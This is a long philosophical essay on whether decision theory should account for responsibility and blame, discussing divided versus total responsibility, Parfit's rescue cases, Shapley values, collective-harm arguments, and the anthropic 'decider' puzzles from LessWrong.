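# Should decision theory take account of responsibility and blame, or only of achieving goals?

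## What responsibility could mean in a theory of choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. Most of the philosophers, economists and statisticians who work on it start from the rule that an agent should choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the average value of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The rule has no term for responsibility. Ethicists and lawyers, however, regularly ask how far an outcome was a particular person's doing. Some writers on choice have brought that question into decision theory, mostly for cases in which several people, or several copies of one agent, determine an outcome together.

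In October 2014 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published "Solving selfishness for UDT", a post about agents who may have exact copies, on the discussion forum LessWrong. In the comments he argued that such an agent's probabilities can't be inferred from its decisions, because an agent with one set of probabilities that takes full responsibility for a joint decision will choose exactly as an agent with a different set that takes only a share. One reader, lackofcheese, saw no reason to consider responsibility, and wrote in *All of lackofcheese's Comments + Replies* that decision theory is "about achieving your goals, not avoiding blame for failing". The same comment used a puzzle about three rooms to attack Armstrong's claim on its own terms, but its opening remark is a more general objection. It amounts to a goal-only view, on which a decision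 theory should rank acts only by how well they achieve the agent's goals.

### Acts, states and outcomes

An act is something the agent can do now. A state is a feature of the world that affects the result and is unknown to the agent. An outcome is what an act yields in a given state. *Decision Theory FAQ* (crazy88, 2013) illustrates these terms with a house worth $100,000 and a fire insurance policy that costs $100.

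| | Fire | No fire |
|---|---|---|
| Insure | No house, $99,900 | House, $100 poorer |
| Do not insure | No house, $0 | House, $0 |

Suppose the chance of fire is 1 in 500 and, for simplicity, that the owner values each outcome at its worth in money. Insuring leaves her with $99,900 of value whether or not the house burns. Going without leaves her with $100,000 in 499 cases out of 500 and nothing in the other, which averages $99,800. These averages are the expected utilities of the two acts. An act's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Insuring has the higher expected utility by $100, so she should insure. If the chance of fire were 1 in 2,000, the average without insurance would rise to $99,950 and she should not insure.

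Utility need not be proportional to money. crazy88 imagines a person with nothing who may take $1 million for certain or an even chance of $3 million. The gamble averages $1.5 million. But if $1 million has a utility of 1,000 for this person and $3 million only 1,500, the gamble has an expected utility of 750, less than the 1,000 of the sure thing. Utilities represent a person's preferences, whatever they are, so someone can give a lower utility to an outcome because she brought it about herself.

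### Causal, evidential and updateless theories

Buying insurance does not change the chance of fire, but some acts do affect how likely the relevant states are. A thief gets the coat whether or not the police charge him, but taking it makes a charge more likely. An agent must therefore consider how probable each state is given the act, and theorists disagree about what "given" should mean.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent ranks acts by what she expects them to cause. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, considers an agent who wakes without knowing whether an exact copy of her faces the same choice. She is almost certain that any copy will decide as she does. If she follows CDT, she ignores the copy's decision when ranking her acts, because she does not cause it.

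Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she ranks each act by how good she expects the outcome to be, given that she does it. Her choice is excellent evidence about the copy's choice, so she counts the consequences of both. Their decisions are linked, meaning that they will come out the same because the two agents reason in the same way. EDT, unlike CDT, lets her use this link.

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai first proposed, an agent picks the plan that looks best before she observes anything, and then follows it. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks her for $10. If it lands heads, he gives her $100, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. Before the toss, the plan of paying has an expected value of $45 (half of $100 minus half of $10), and the plan of refusing has an expected value of zero. Once she has seen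 tails, paying only loses her $10, but an agent who follows UDT still pays. lackofcheese describes the theory's odd-looking decisions as accepting losses in the actual world for gains in a world that might have been. When copies of the agent follow the same plan, she assesses it by everything they all do.

The theory has gaps that bear on shared choices. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* presents it as a method for a single player that offers little when several players have their own goals. *SUDT*, which sets out a simplified version, calls the full theory "somewhat underspecified" and says its followers know how to solve only very symmetric games. Those easily include a choice shared by ten copies of one agent, but may not include one shared by ten strangers on a committee.

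### Judging a past act and choosing a future one

In ordinary life, much talk of responsibility concerns acts already done, and part of the dispute comes from applying that talk to an agent who has yet to act. King Carl of Sweden's victory in 1700 illustrates the difference. With 8,000 men, he attacked a Russian army about ten times as large, and won because an unexpected blizzard blinded the Russians. crazy88, following a textbook by Martin Peterson, calls the decision right, because it turned out at least as well as any alternative could have, but also irrational, because the king had no good reason at the time to expect a victory. Only the standard of rationality can guide a choice, because nobody can know the actual outcome in advance.

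Blame doesn't exactly match either standard. If Carl had lost, his critics could have faulted him for recklessness, whereas a commander who lost after a sound decision would have a defence. A comment under *Causality and Moral Responsibility*, another LessWrong post, distinguishes responsibility as the mere ability to respond to a situation from responsibility as deserving praise or blame. A person can have that ability without deserving either. An agent can also know before she acts which options others would hold her responsible for choosing. *Moral Responsibility and Individual Choice* (Binder and Hees, 2015) defines a "responsibility function" that picks out these options in any choice situation.

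Knowing it does not yet give her a reason to choose differently. If she expects colleagues to shun her after a failure, the goal-only view lets her count the shunning among the outcomes, along with the fine and the lost afternoon. She may also approve of a practice of blaming people because it improves their conduct. In both cases blame is one more thing with consequences, and her rule for choosing stays the same.

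### Where responsibility might enter

Responsibility could enter more deeply as a weight on the effects of a shared choice. The agent works out what she and the others will jointly bring about, then decides how much of it to count as the effect of her own decision. If the joint effect is worth 90 and she gives herself a third of it, she adds 30 to her sum. Armstrong's technical report *Anthropics* (2012) calls this weight "impact responsibility". It doesn't depend on guilt, since an agent could apply it to a windfall as well as to a disaster, even with no notion that someone might hold her to account.

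Responsibility could instead be something the agent values. Then the formula stays as it is and the utilities change. A committee member may be glad to receive a prize but unwilling to vote it to herself. The prize is the same either way, but she ranks the two histories differently. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, the economist Sen (1997) calls this process significance, meaning that a person's preferences may depend on how a choice comes about, including who makes it. He treats such concerns as part of the theory of maximising behaviour, so a theorist who accepts them need not give up the idea of choosing the best available option.

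Finally, responsibility could provide a standard for judging whether an agent chose well. If someone follows a theory exactly and does badly, the fault could lie with the theory, the agent, or only her situation. We would use this standard to judge the agent and, through her, the theory she used. To do so, we need an account of when she is responsible for an outcome. On a common account, she is responsible if at some point she had a strategy that would have prevented it. But *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) and *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) both point out that in group decisions this test can leave nobody responsible.

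People who argue about "responsibility in decision theory" often mean different things on this list. Armstrong meant a weight. The remark that decision theory is not about avoiding blame reads most naturally as an objection to using blame as a standard, or to valuing a clean record above a good result. This difference may explain why Armstrong replied by defending a way of counting and never mentioned blame.

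### Ten voters who must all say yes

lackofcheese had a sharper complaint about the weight itself. Let a theorist rescale the value of each possible world by a number of his own choosing, and he can make almost any probabilities fit almost any decision; that two of Armstrong's combinations then agree would be trivial. Armstrong accepted the description and denied that the number was arbitrary. His example was a policy that benefits ten people and passes only if all ten vote for it. A voter might credit her own yes with the whole gain from having the policy, he said, or with only a tenth of it.

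In this example, a group of ten gains a total benefit of 100 if all ten vote yes, and nothing otherwise. Under total responsibility, each voter counts the whole effect of the shared choice, 100, as the effect of her own decision. Under divided responsibility, each counts the effect divided by the number of participants, which is 10. A third quantity, marginal contribution, is the difference one participant makes when everyone else's choice is held fixed. If the other nine vote yes, a single voter moves the result from 0 to 100. She is pivotal, meaning that her choice would change the outcome given what the others do. The table shows the case where all ten vote yes and a variant in which six votes would have been enough.

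| Counting rule | Each voter counts | Sum over ten voters |
|---|---|---|
| Total responsibility | 100 | 1,000 |
| Divided responsibility | 10 | 100 |
| Marginal contribution, ten votes needed | 100 | 1,000 |
| Marginal contribution, six votes needed | 0 | 0 |

Crediting each of the ten voters with a tenth of the benefit gives a total equal to what the group actually receives, whereas crediting each with the whole benefit gives ten times that amount. Under unanimity, marginal contribution gives the same figures as total responsibility, but this depends on the voting rule. If six votes are enough and all ten voters vote yes, no single vote is pivotal, so each voter's marginal contribution is zero, while the other two rules give the same figures as before. Marginal contribution and total responsibility can also differ under uncertainty. If a voter under the unanimity rule thinks that each of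 the others has an independent 90 per cent chance of voting yes, the chance that all nine do is about 39 per cent, and her expected marginal contribution is about 39 per cent of the benefit.

Armstrong found division the more intuitive rule in many ways. He suggested replacing the unanimity requirement with a rule under which each yes vote brings about a tenth of the policy. As long as everyone votes alike, he argued, it is hard to see what has changed. lackofcheese granted that this was reasonable but saw a problem for Armstrong's claim about probabilities. If the tenth comes from having ten voters, then the number to divide by is the number of agents who take part in the linked decision, whereas Armstrong's claim required the number who cannot tell themselves apart.

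A sum that exceeds the total does not by itself show that anyone chose wrongly, because no voter adds the ten figures together when she decides. If the policy costs nothing, she votes yes under either rule, since 100 and 10 are both greater than 0. Division can change a choice only when it applies unevenly, either because some costs are not divided or because the number of participants differs between possible worlds.

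Suppose, then, that every yes vote costs the voter 25 and that the ten decisions are linked. A voter who weighs the whole benefit against her own cost gets 100 less 25 and votes yes. The others reason likewise, and the group pays 250 for something worth 100. A voter who counts only a tenth of the benefit gets 10 less 25 and votes no, which is better for everyone. But a goal-only theorist can justify the same no vote without dividing the benefit. The first voter went wrong by counting the benefit for ten people and the cost for one. If her decision settles all ten votes, it also settles all ten costs, so a voter who cares about the group should compare 100 with 250 and vote no.

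### What each side claims

That answer illustrates the goal-only view, on which an agent needs only probabilities, utilities, and an account of what depends on her choice. If she minds being responsible for certain outcomes, that belongs in the utilities. Reproach from other people belongs among the outcomes. A separate weight for responsibility is unnecessary if it doesn't change how she ranks her options, and if it does, it can lead her away from the option she expects to serve her goals best. Armstrong came close to this position. *Anthropics* ends with the observation that agents can solve many problems about copies without working out impact responsibility, and in the 2014 thread he said that every such pairing of probabilities with responsibility breaks down when compared with UDT.

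Opponents can reply that "what depends on her choice" only restates the original question. A follower of CDT counts only what her own act causes, while a follower of UDT counts what every agent on the same plan does. Each has taken a view about which effects are hers, and her goals do not determine which view to take. The choice between these views is still disputed. In *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, DiGiovanni asks why so many people on LessWrong are confident that an agent controls the policy of everyone who sufficiently resembles her, when the intuition that she should cooperate with an exact copy is compatible with other accounts. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* keeps the practical recommendations but bases them on something like cooperation with one's past self, which it treats as a consideration outside decision theory.

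Another objection to the goal-only view starts from commitments. A promise or a duty of office can give a person a reason to act that does not depend on what she wants and may go against her interest. *Instrumental Rationality versus Practical* (2016), discussing Sen, holds that such reasons are compatible with maximisation if maximising just means pursuing the ends that seem best on critical reflection. Goal-only theorists can take this as a concession, since the commitment has become one of the agent's ends. But their opponents can reply that if any reason that survives reflection may count as a goal, then so may the wish that a certain harm should not be one's own doing, and a theory concerned only with achieving goals no longer excludes responsibility.

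## Parfit's rescue mission: a share of the credit or the difference made

When ten voters had to agree, dividing the benefit by ten could change a choice only if something else in the comparison was not divided. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a case of this kind in chapter 3 of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Floodwater has trapped a hundred miners in a shaft. If four people stand on a platform, their weight will raise a lift and bring all the miners out. Three people are on their way there, and a woman we can call Ann could be the fourth. She could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people by herself. If she does, a fifth person will take her place on the platform.

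Suppose Ann gives herself an equal share of whatever her group achieves. As one of four rescuers, she counts a quarter of the hundred lives saved, or 25. Parfit does the sum with the fifth person there as well, which makes her share 20. Both figures are larger than the ten she could save alone, so she goes to the mine, and ten people die whom she could have saved without losing any of the miners. Parfit calls this way of applying divided responsibility to lives saved the Share-of-the-Total View, and he lists it first among his five mistakes in moral mathematics.

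Parfit considers a repair in which Ann subtracts from her own share the amount by which she lowers the others' shares. With all five on the platform, her presence lowers each of the other four shares from 25 to 20. Subtracting those four losses of 5 from her own 20 leaves nothing, so she goes to save the ten. But the repaired rule fails in his Second Rescue Mission, where there is no fifth person, the lift won't rise without Ann, and she could save fifty people elsewhere. Her share of the hundred is 25, and the others lose nothing by her joining, so she leaves to save the fifty and the hundred die. To avoid this, she would have to add the 75 lives by which she raises the shares of the other three, which brings her total to 100. That total is no longer a share but her marginal contribution, the number of extra people who live if she joins, and Parfit recommends that she use it.

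| Counting rule | First mission: joining, against 10 lives elsewhere | Second mission: joining, against 50 lives elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Divided responsibility | 20 or 25 (wrong choice) | 25 (wrong choice) |
| Total responsibility | 100 (wrong choice) | 100 (right choice) |
| Marginal contribution | 0 (right choice) | 100 (right choice) |

Total responsibility, which doesn't divide the credit, also leads Ann to the mine in the first mission. Both losing rules fail there because they count what the group achieves with her but not what it would achieve without her.

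In the second mission, the four rescuers' marginal contributions, like those of the ten voters, add up to more than the total. Parfit sees no objection to this, since each saves the hundred with the help of the others. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* makes the same point with a debate before three judges. If a debater wins by two votes to one, she needed both votes and her own efforts to win, so three people each made the whole difference to one victory.

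### Two gunmen and one victim

Marginal contribution has its own difficulty when more people act than the effect requires. In another of Parfit's cases, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. The death is overdetermined, meaning it had more than one sufficient cause. Neither shot makes a difference, given the other. If an act can be wrong only because of the difference it makes, neither murderer acts wrongly, which Parfit regards as absurd.

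Parfit asks instead what a set of acts does together. X's shot is wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm the victim. To keep the set from including everybody, Parfit counts only the acts of the smallest group of people such that the victim would have escaped if they had all acted differently. The victim would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but the smallest such group is just X and Y.

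The test can pick out someone other than the direct killer. Suppose X has tricked the man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save someone else's life, but only by an act that also kills the man at once and painlessly. X alone forms the smallest group, because without the poison Y would not have acted as he did. Parfit concludes that Y does what he ought to do and that X is the real murderer. The test gives a less definite answer if five people stand on the miners' platform when four would have been enough. The miners would have died if any two of the five had stayed away, so there are ten smallest groups, and Parfit grants that his definition needs a further clause.

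Knowing whether a set of acts is right or wrong is not enough to know what any one member of the group should do. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference*, considers the idea that groups have their own duties, and points out that an individual is only a member of the group. Perhaps each member inherits the group's duty, but that duty may conflict with her duty to do the most good she can by herself, and she would then need another rule to settle the conflict.

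Parfit's treatment of coordination shows how such a conflict can arise. Two people do best if both choose plan B, second best if both choose plan A, and badly if they choose differently. If both choose A, each has done as well as she could given the other's choice, though together they could have done better. Parfit says that they may have acted wrongly together although each acted rightly. He is judging their acts here by what would in fact have been best. While still deciding, he says, a person should consider what the other is likely to do, so if she is sure the other will choose A, she should choose A too. Baum (2025), in *Doing Wrong with Others*, proposes a "multi-agent consequentialism" for such problems, starting from the familiar view that an act is right if and only if no alternative has better consequences.

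In the case of the gunmen, we can also ask separately whether X is responsible for the death and whether he chose wrongly. Vallentyne (2010), in *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, holds an agent responsible for an outcome roughly to the extent that her choice raised its chance and she believed it would. Someone who punctures a sound tyre is more responsible for the flat than someone who punctures a tyre in very poor condition. If Y was certain to shoot and hit, X's shot did not raise the chance of death, so on this account X isn't responsible for it. But Vallentyne adds that a choice can be wrong even if the agent is not responsible for the outcome, and that an agent who believes her choice makes harm more likely is responsible at least for choosing it. We can therefore fault a gunman who knew nothing of the other. It is harder to fault a gunman in this way if he knew that the victim was about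 to die anyway, so his case still needs Parfit's appeal to the set of acts.

### Sharing out the credit

A group that wants to divide credit for a joint result can use the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Imagine the participants joining one at a time, and note how much the total rises when a given person arrives. Her Shapley value is the average of that rise over all possible orders of joining. In symbols, if v(S) is what a group S can achieve and there are n participants, it is

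(1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of [v(those before her, plus her) − v(those before her)].

The ten voters who must all say yes to gain 100 can join in 10! = 3,628,800 orders. In each order, the total stays at 0 until the last voter joins, then jumps to 100. Each voter is last in 9! = 362,880 orders, a tenth of them, so each has a Shapley value of 10. If six votes were enough, the sixth voter to join would raise the total to 100. Each voter is sixth in a tenth of the orders, so her Shapley value would still be 10, although her marginal contribution would be zero.

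The figures always add up to the total. People who contribute the same amount get the same credit, and the order in which they actually joined does not matter. *Shapley values*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists these three properties. The forum is a site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, a post on the same forum, argued that donors and charities should measure their impact by their Shapley values. He admitted to "enthusiasm on the verge of partisanship". He was arguing against the use of counterfactual impact, which is another name for marginal contribution. In his first example, two donors have $1,000 each. Project P needs both donations and produces 15 units of good. Each donor could instead produce 10 units alone by giving elsewhere. If both fund P, each can claim a counterfactual impact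 of 15, since P would have produced nothing without her donation. If both give elsewhere, each can claim only 10, although the total is 20. Shapley values rank the two outcomes correctly, because each donor gets 7.5 from funding P and 10 from giving elsewhere.

The total good for every combination of choices shows what has gone wrong.

| | Other donor funds P | Other donor gives elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
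| She funds P | 15 | 10 |
| She gives elsewhere | 10 | 20 |

This is Parfit's coordination problem with numbers added. A donor who compares 15 with 10 in Sempere's way assumes that the other donor funds P in one case and gives elsewhere in the other. If she holds the other's choice fixed, comparing marginal contributions correctly leads her to match it. Suppose she thinks the other will fund P with probability p. Funding P then yields an expected total of 10 + 5p, and giving elsewhere yields 20 − 10p, so she should fund P only if p is above two-thirds. A simple use of the Shapley value does not take account of this probability. She would compare 7.5 with 10 and give elsewhere even if the other donor had already paid for P, and the total would be 10 instead of 15.

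Ann would do no better at the mine by using the Shapley value. If all five rescuers take part, the fourth to arrive makes it possible to save the hundred miners, and Ann is fourth in a fifth of the possible orders of arrival. Her Shapley value is therefore 20 lives, the same as her equal share, and if she acts on it, the ten people elsewhere die.

Defenders of the Shapley value worry about a real mistake. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* warns that donors who are careless with counterfactuals may overcount or undercount their contribution and so make worse decisions. If three foundations each claim full credit for a joint success, a reader who adds up their reports will count it three times. The Shapley value prevents this, and it is a reasonable way to split a prize or judge a track record.

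A donor can also adapt the Shapley value for choosing, by treating everyone who has already committed as part of the situation and sharing credit only among those still undecided. If she is the only one left, her Shapley value is simply her marginal contribution. The same is true of a whole group that decides as a single agent. In both cases the adapted rule guides choice well, but only because it no longer divides any credit. A rule can share credit fairly and still be a poor guide to choice, because the shares have to add up to a fixed total, while a person choosing an act only needs to know how the world would differ if she chose another.

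### A small chance of a large effect

If people are judged by the difference each one makes, nearly everyone in a large group seems to be excused, because a single vote or purchase almost never changes the result. Parfit replied that expected value should include even a tiny chance of a large effect. He cited an estimate that one vote in a large, closely fought state has about a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. If the better candidate would bring an average net benefit of b to each of 200 million Americans, the expected benefit of a vote is 200 million × b ÷ 100 million, or 2b. On these figures, a voter who cares equally about everyone has reason to vote if b is more than half the burden of voting to her.

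Kagan developed this reply with the example of buying a factory-farmed chicken. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases then change nothing. But a buyer who has no idea how many he has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so the expected effect of her purchase is one more chicken ordered. If a chicken's suffering counts as −10 and her pleasure as +3, buying has an expected value of −7. The size of the crate makes no difference, since a larger crate lowers the chance and raises the effect in proportion.

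Kagan then refines the calculation. A buyer is pivotal only if the day's sales are an exact multiple of 25. If 50 people buy a chicken, all 50 are pivotal, because one purchase fewer would have meant one crate fewer. If 67 do, nobody is pivotal, not even the fiftieth buyer, because another customer would have made the fiftieth purchase in her place. The two crates are then overdetermined, like the death of the man with two bullets in him. A buyer who knows nothing about the day's total still has a 1 in 25 chance that it is a multiple of 25, so the expected effect of her purchase remains one chicken.

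Dividing the harm equally would also give each buyer roughly one chicken. Yet Kagan rejects division as "creative bookkeeping", because a share of what a group does has no particular connection with the results of one member's act. The two methods give different answers if the buyer learns that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today. Her equal share of the 50 chickens on order is then about three-quarters of a chicken, but her purchase affects none. Kagan accepts that a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, then has no objection to her buying the chicken, apart from any influence on other people.

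Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that people usually know something that makes the calculation wrong. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts each month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and lets a neighbour burn the rest in a stove. If sales ever exceeded 18,000, Richard would print 25,000 the next month. For one purchase to have an expected effect of one extra T-shirt, it would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering the increase, but the real chance is far smaller. If monthly sales followed a bell curve centred on 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, the chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy would be about 1 in 80 billion.

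Budolfson thinks the meat trade has similar buffers. Wholesalers sell surplus meat to dog-food plants, and ranchers absorb bad years by feeding their cattle less. The chance of being pivotal therefore depends mostly on how far demand is from the nearest threshold, and much less on how many people are buying.

Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, concedes that no one can prove from first principles that buying a chicken does more expected harm than good, since that depends on the buyer's evidence. But he thinks Budolfson overestimates how much evidence buyers have. Buffers spread the thresholds further apart without removing them, and a rarer threshold may bring a larger change when someone crosses it. Lower profits this year may also lead some ranchers to raise fewer cattle, or none, in later years. An ordinary shopper knows that buffers exist but not where they put the thresholds,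 and Hedden doubts that industry experts know either. Richard's customers, by contrast, know both his sales record and his rule for printing. Hedden admits that his argument would weaken if producers tended to keep demand well away from the thresholds, as Richard does, but he sees little reason to expect this from many independent firms.

He also notes that the expected effect can be much smaller than one chicken and still rule out the purchase. If a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred chickens, an expected effect of about a hundredth of a chicken is enough. This leaves a wide margin for error, though not nearly wide enough if the chicken market really resembled Richard's basement. Budolfson also criticized Norcross's earlier version of the chicken argument, and Norcross has replied that these criticisms don't undermine his and Kagan's calculations.

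### Differences too small to feel

Nefsky has raised a different objection. In a survey of what she calls collective harm cases, she distinguishes a tiny chance of making a difference from a chance of making only a tiny difference. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) discusses this survey. For tiny chances, she draws on Budolfson's point about buffers. Tiny differences raise the further question of whether there is any threshold to cross.

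Kagan's example, adapted from Parfit, is a torture machine with a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person. The victim feels nothing when all the switches are off and is in agony when they are all on, but he can't feel the effect of any single switch. Kagan argues that such a case is impossible as described. If the victim is asked at each setting whether he is in pain, he answers no at the start and yes at the end. His answer must therefore change between two neighbouring settings, and those two settings must feel different to him.

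Nefsky (2011) replies that Kagan dismisses the ancient sorites puzzle too quickly. In that puzzle, adding one grain never seems to turn scattered sand into a heap, yet adding enough grains does. She adds that a victim's answers need not match exactly how he feels, and that Kagan shows at most that some setting feels different from the one before, not that it feels worse. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, agrees that she has exposed serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument, but maintains that she has not shown its conclusion to be false.

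Hedden tries to reach the conclusion without relying on what the victim reports. "Exactly as painful as" works like "exactly as tall as". If each setting were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be exactly as painful as the first, which it isn't. So at least one switch must change the pain, even if the victim can't tell which.

He also has an argument that doesn't require anyone to find the switch that matters. Suppose one of the thousand people thinks the number of others who will flip their switches is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999. The total is then equally likely to be any number from 0 to 999 if she leaves hers alone, or from 1 to 1,000 if she flips it. The outcomes from 1 to 999 have the same probability either way and cancel out, so the expected harm of flipping is a thousandth of the difference between no pain and agony. If agony counts as −1,000 and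 no pain as 0, flipping her switch lowers the expected value by 1, which is again the figure she would get by dividing the harm equally.

This calculation depends on her having no idea what the others will do. If she knew that exactly 777 others would flip, the cancelling would no longer help her, and she would have to ask what the 778th switch does by itself. Hedden describes another case, which expected value cannot settle. Infinitely many people each have a switch, and everyone goes to hell if infinitely many flip theirs and to heaven if only finitely many do. One more flip cannot turn a finite number of flips into an infinite one, so nobody has even a small chance of making things worse by flipping.

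Although Nefsky criticizes Kagan, she still thinks consequences matter. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky 2023) examines a proposal by Wieland and van Oeveren that bases a person's reasons on her participation in what a group does. Nefsky argues that any adequate account must also show how the person's own choice can influence the outcome, and that other moral considerations can only build on that. On her view, a factory owner's membership in the group that polluted the air is not enough to explain why he should stop polluting.

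## Ten donors and a coin: when being asked to decide changes the sums

In a problem devised by Psy-Kosh, a commenter on LessWrong, people learn something about the world from the fact that they have a choice to make, unlike Parfit's rescuers and Kagan's shoppers. In a later restatement on the forum, ten people all want a charity to receive as much money as possible. An organiser puts them in separate rooms and tosses a fair coin. On heads he makes one of them, picked at random, a "decider". On tails he makes nine of them deciders. He tells each person whether she is a decider, but not how many other deciders there are, and then asks every decider to say "yea" or "nay". His donation to the charity depends on the coin and the answers.

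| | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) |
|---|---|---|
| Every decider says yea | $100 | $1,000 |
| Every decider says nay | $700 | $700 |
| Deciders disagree | Cannot happen | $0 |

Suppose the ten agree on an answer before the toss. Saying yea gives an expected donation of half of $1,000 plus half of $100, or $550, while saying nay gives $700 for certain. They should therefore agree on nay.

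One of them learns that she is a decider. This had a 90 per cent chance of happening on tails and a 10 per cent chance on heads, so by Bayes' rule her probability for tails rises from one half to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.05), or 90 per cent. If she assumes that any other deciders will answer as she does, yea has an expected donation of 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, against $700 for nay. She therefore says yea, and every other decider does too, for the same reason. Over many repetitions, the charity averages $550 a time, when it would have received $700 a time if they had said nay.

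All ten know before the toss that at least one of them will become a decider, and that any decider will then prefer yea. An agent who follows UDT avoids the loss by keeping to the plan of saying nay. But under the restatement, that answer earns credit only if it comes with an explanation of what is wrong with the calculation that gives $910.

### Green rooms and green marbles

Psy-Kosh was simplifying a puzzle that LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, set in *Outlawing Anthropics* (2009). An unknown binary digit of pi serves as the coin. On heads, 18 copies of you wake in green rooms and 2 in red rooms, and on tails the numbers are reversed. The experimenter asks the copies in green rooms whether he should give $1 to every copy in a green room and take $3 from every copy in a red one. He does it only if they all say yes. The copies care about one another, so they count the total, which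 is a gain of $12 on heads and a loss of $52 on tails. A copy who wakes in a green room gives heads a probability of 90 per cent and expects a gain of $5.60 from saying yes. Before the experiment, the same policy had an expected loss of $20.

Yudkowsky took this as an argument against updating on anthropic evidence, which is evidence an observer gets from her own existence or position. The conclusion made him uneasy because he thought that, without such evidence, a person might have to conclude that she is a Boltzmann brain, a mind formed by a random fluctuation.

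Psy-Kosh's reply, *Actually… how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?*, removed the copies. Twenty people each draw a marble from a bucket that holds either 18 green and 2 red marbles or 18 red and 2 green. Everyone who draws green must answer, and the payments are as before. A green marble is nine times as likely to come from the mostly green bucket, so anyone who draws one should be 90 per cent confident that the bucket is mostly green. The clash with the plan remains, although the number of people is fixed and nobody has been copied. Yudkowsky added a note to his post saying that Psy-Kosh had made the puzzle non-anthropic. The clash therefore can't come only from the rules philosophers dispute for reasoning when the number of observers is uncertain, such as the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA).

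It doesn't come from selfishness either. In another of Yudkowsky's versions, the agents care only about paperclips, and the bet creates one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails. An agent in a green room expects to gain 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 of a paperclip by accepting, although beforehand the policy of accepting had an expected loss of one paperclip. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky in conversation that such an agent should divide the responsibility. Yudkowsky reported that his first reaction was "Ewwww", but the division does make the agent's choice match her plan. On heads she is one of 18 who together create a paperclip, and on tails she is one of two who together destroy three. Her expected value is then 0.9 × 1/18 − 0.1 × 3/2 = −0.1, so she refuses the bet, as she would have planned to.

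### Why division restores the plan

The donors can use Bostrom's rule too. A decider credits herself with a ninth of the donation on tails and all of it on heads. Yea is then worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110 to her, and nay is worth 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140, so she says nay.

This is no accident of the numbers. Call the possible results of the toss "worlds". Let p(w) be the probability of world w before the toss, k(w) the number of deciders in it, and V(w) the donation there if every decider gives a certain answer. With ten people, each has a chance of k(w)/10 of being a decider in world w. Bayes' rule then gives

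P(w, given that she is a decider) = p(w) × k(w) ÷ K,

where K is the sum of p(w) × k(w) over all worlds, or the number of deciders that one should expect before the toss. If she now divides the donation in each world by the number of deciders there, her sum is

the sum over all worlds of [p(w) × k(w) ÷ K] × [V(w) ÷ k(w)] = (1/K) × the sum over all worlds of p(w) × V(w).

The factor k(w) cancels because becoming a decider multiplies each world's weight by the number of deciders in it, and dividing removes the same number. This leaves the plan's expected value before the toss, divided by K. Here K is half of 1 plus half of 9, or 5, so the two plans are worth $550 ÷ 5 = $110 and $700 ÷ 5 = $140. Since K is the same for both answers, a decider who updates and divides will rank them as the planners did, whatever the amounts of money. The proof assumes that each of the ten donors has the same chance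 of becoming a decider, and it compares only cases in which all the deciders give the same answer.

One LessWrong reader said that the figure of $110 didn't look right. Nobody expects the charity to receive that amount, but the same reader found a rule under which the figure makes literal sense. Suppose the organiser splits the donation equally among the deciders, and each passes her share on to the charity. A decider then expects to pass on $110 if they all say yea and $140 if they all say nay. Before she knows whether she is a decider, she expects to pass on half as much, $55 or $70. Across all ten people, these shares add up to $550 and $700, the amounts the charity can expect.

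### Two answers that support themselves

The $910 figure depends on the other deciders doing whatever she does. A follower of CDT cannot assume this, so she has to work out her own marginal contribution. Given the 90 per cent probability of tails, the expected donations are as follows.

| | She says yea | She says nay |
|---|---|---|
| Any other deciders say yea | $910 | $70 |
| Any other deciders say nay | $10 | $700 |

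If the others say yea, saying nay loses the $1,000 donation on tails and leaves only a 10 per cent chance of $700 on heads. If they say nay, saying yea loses the $700 on tails and leaves a 10 per cent chance of $100 on heads. So she should give the answer she expects the others to give. Unanimous yea and unanimous nay are both Nash equilibria, sets of choices that nobody can improve on by changing only her own. CDT doesn't favour either without a further belief about what the others will do. If she thinks each of the eight others who would decide on tails would independently say yea with the same probability, she should say yea only when that probability is above about 71 per cent.

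The donors therefore face the same sort of coordination problem as Parfit's pair, who do best with plan B but may get stuck on plan A. One LessWrong commenter compared the donors to two friends who have agreed to meet at a pizzeria. If one of them learns on the way that another pizzeria is better, she should still go to the one they agreed on, because they would rather eat together than apart.

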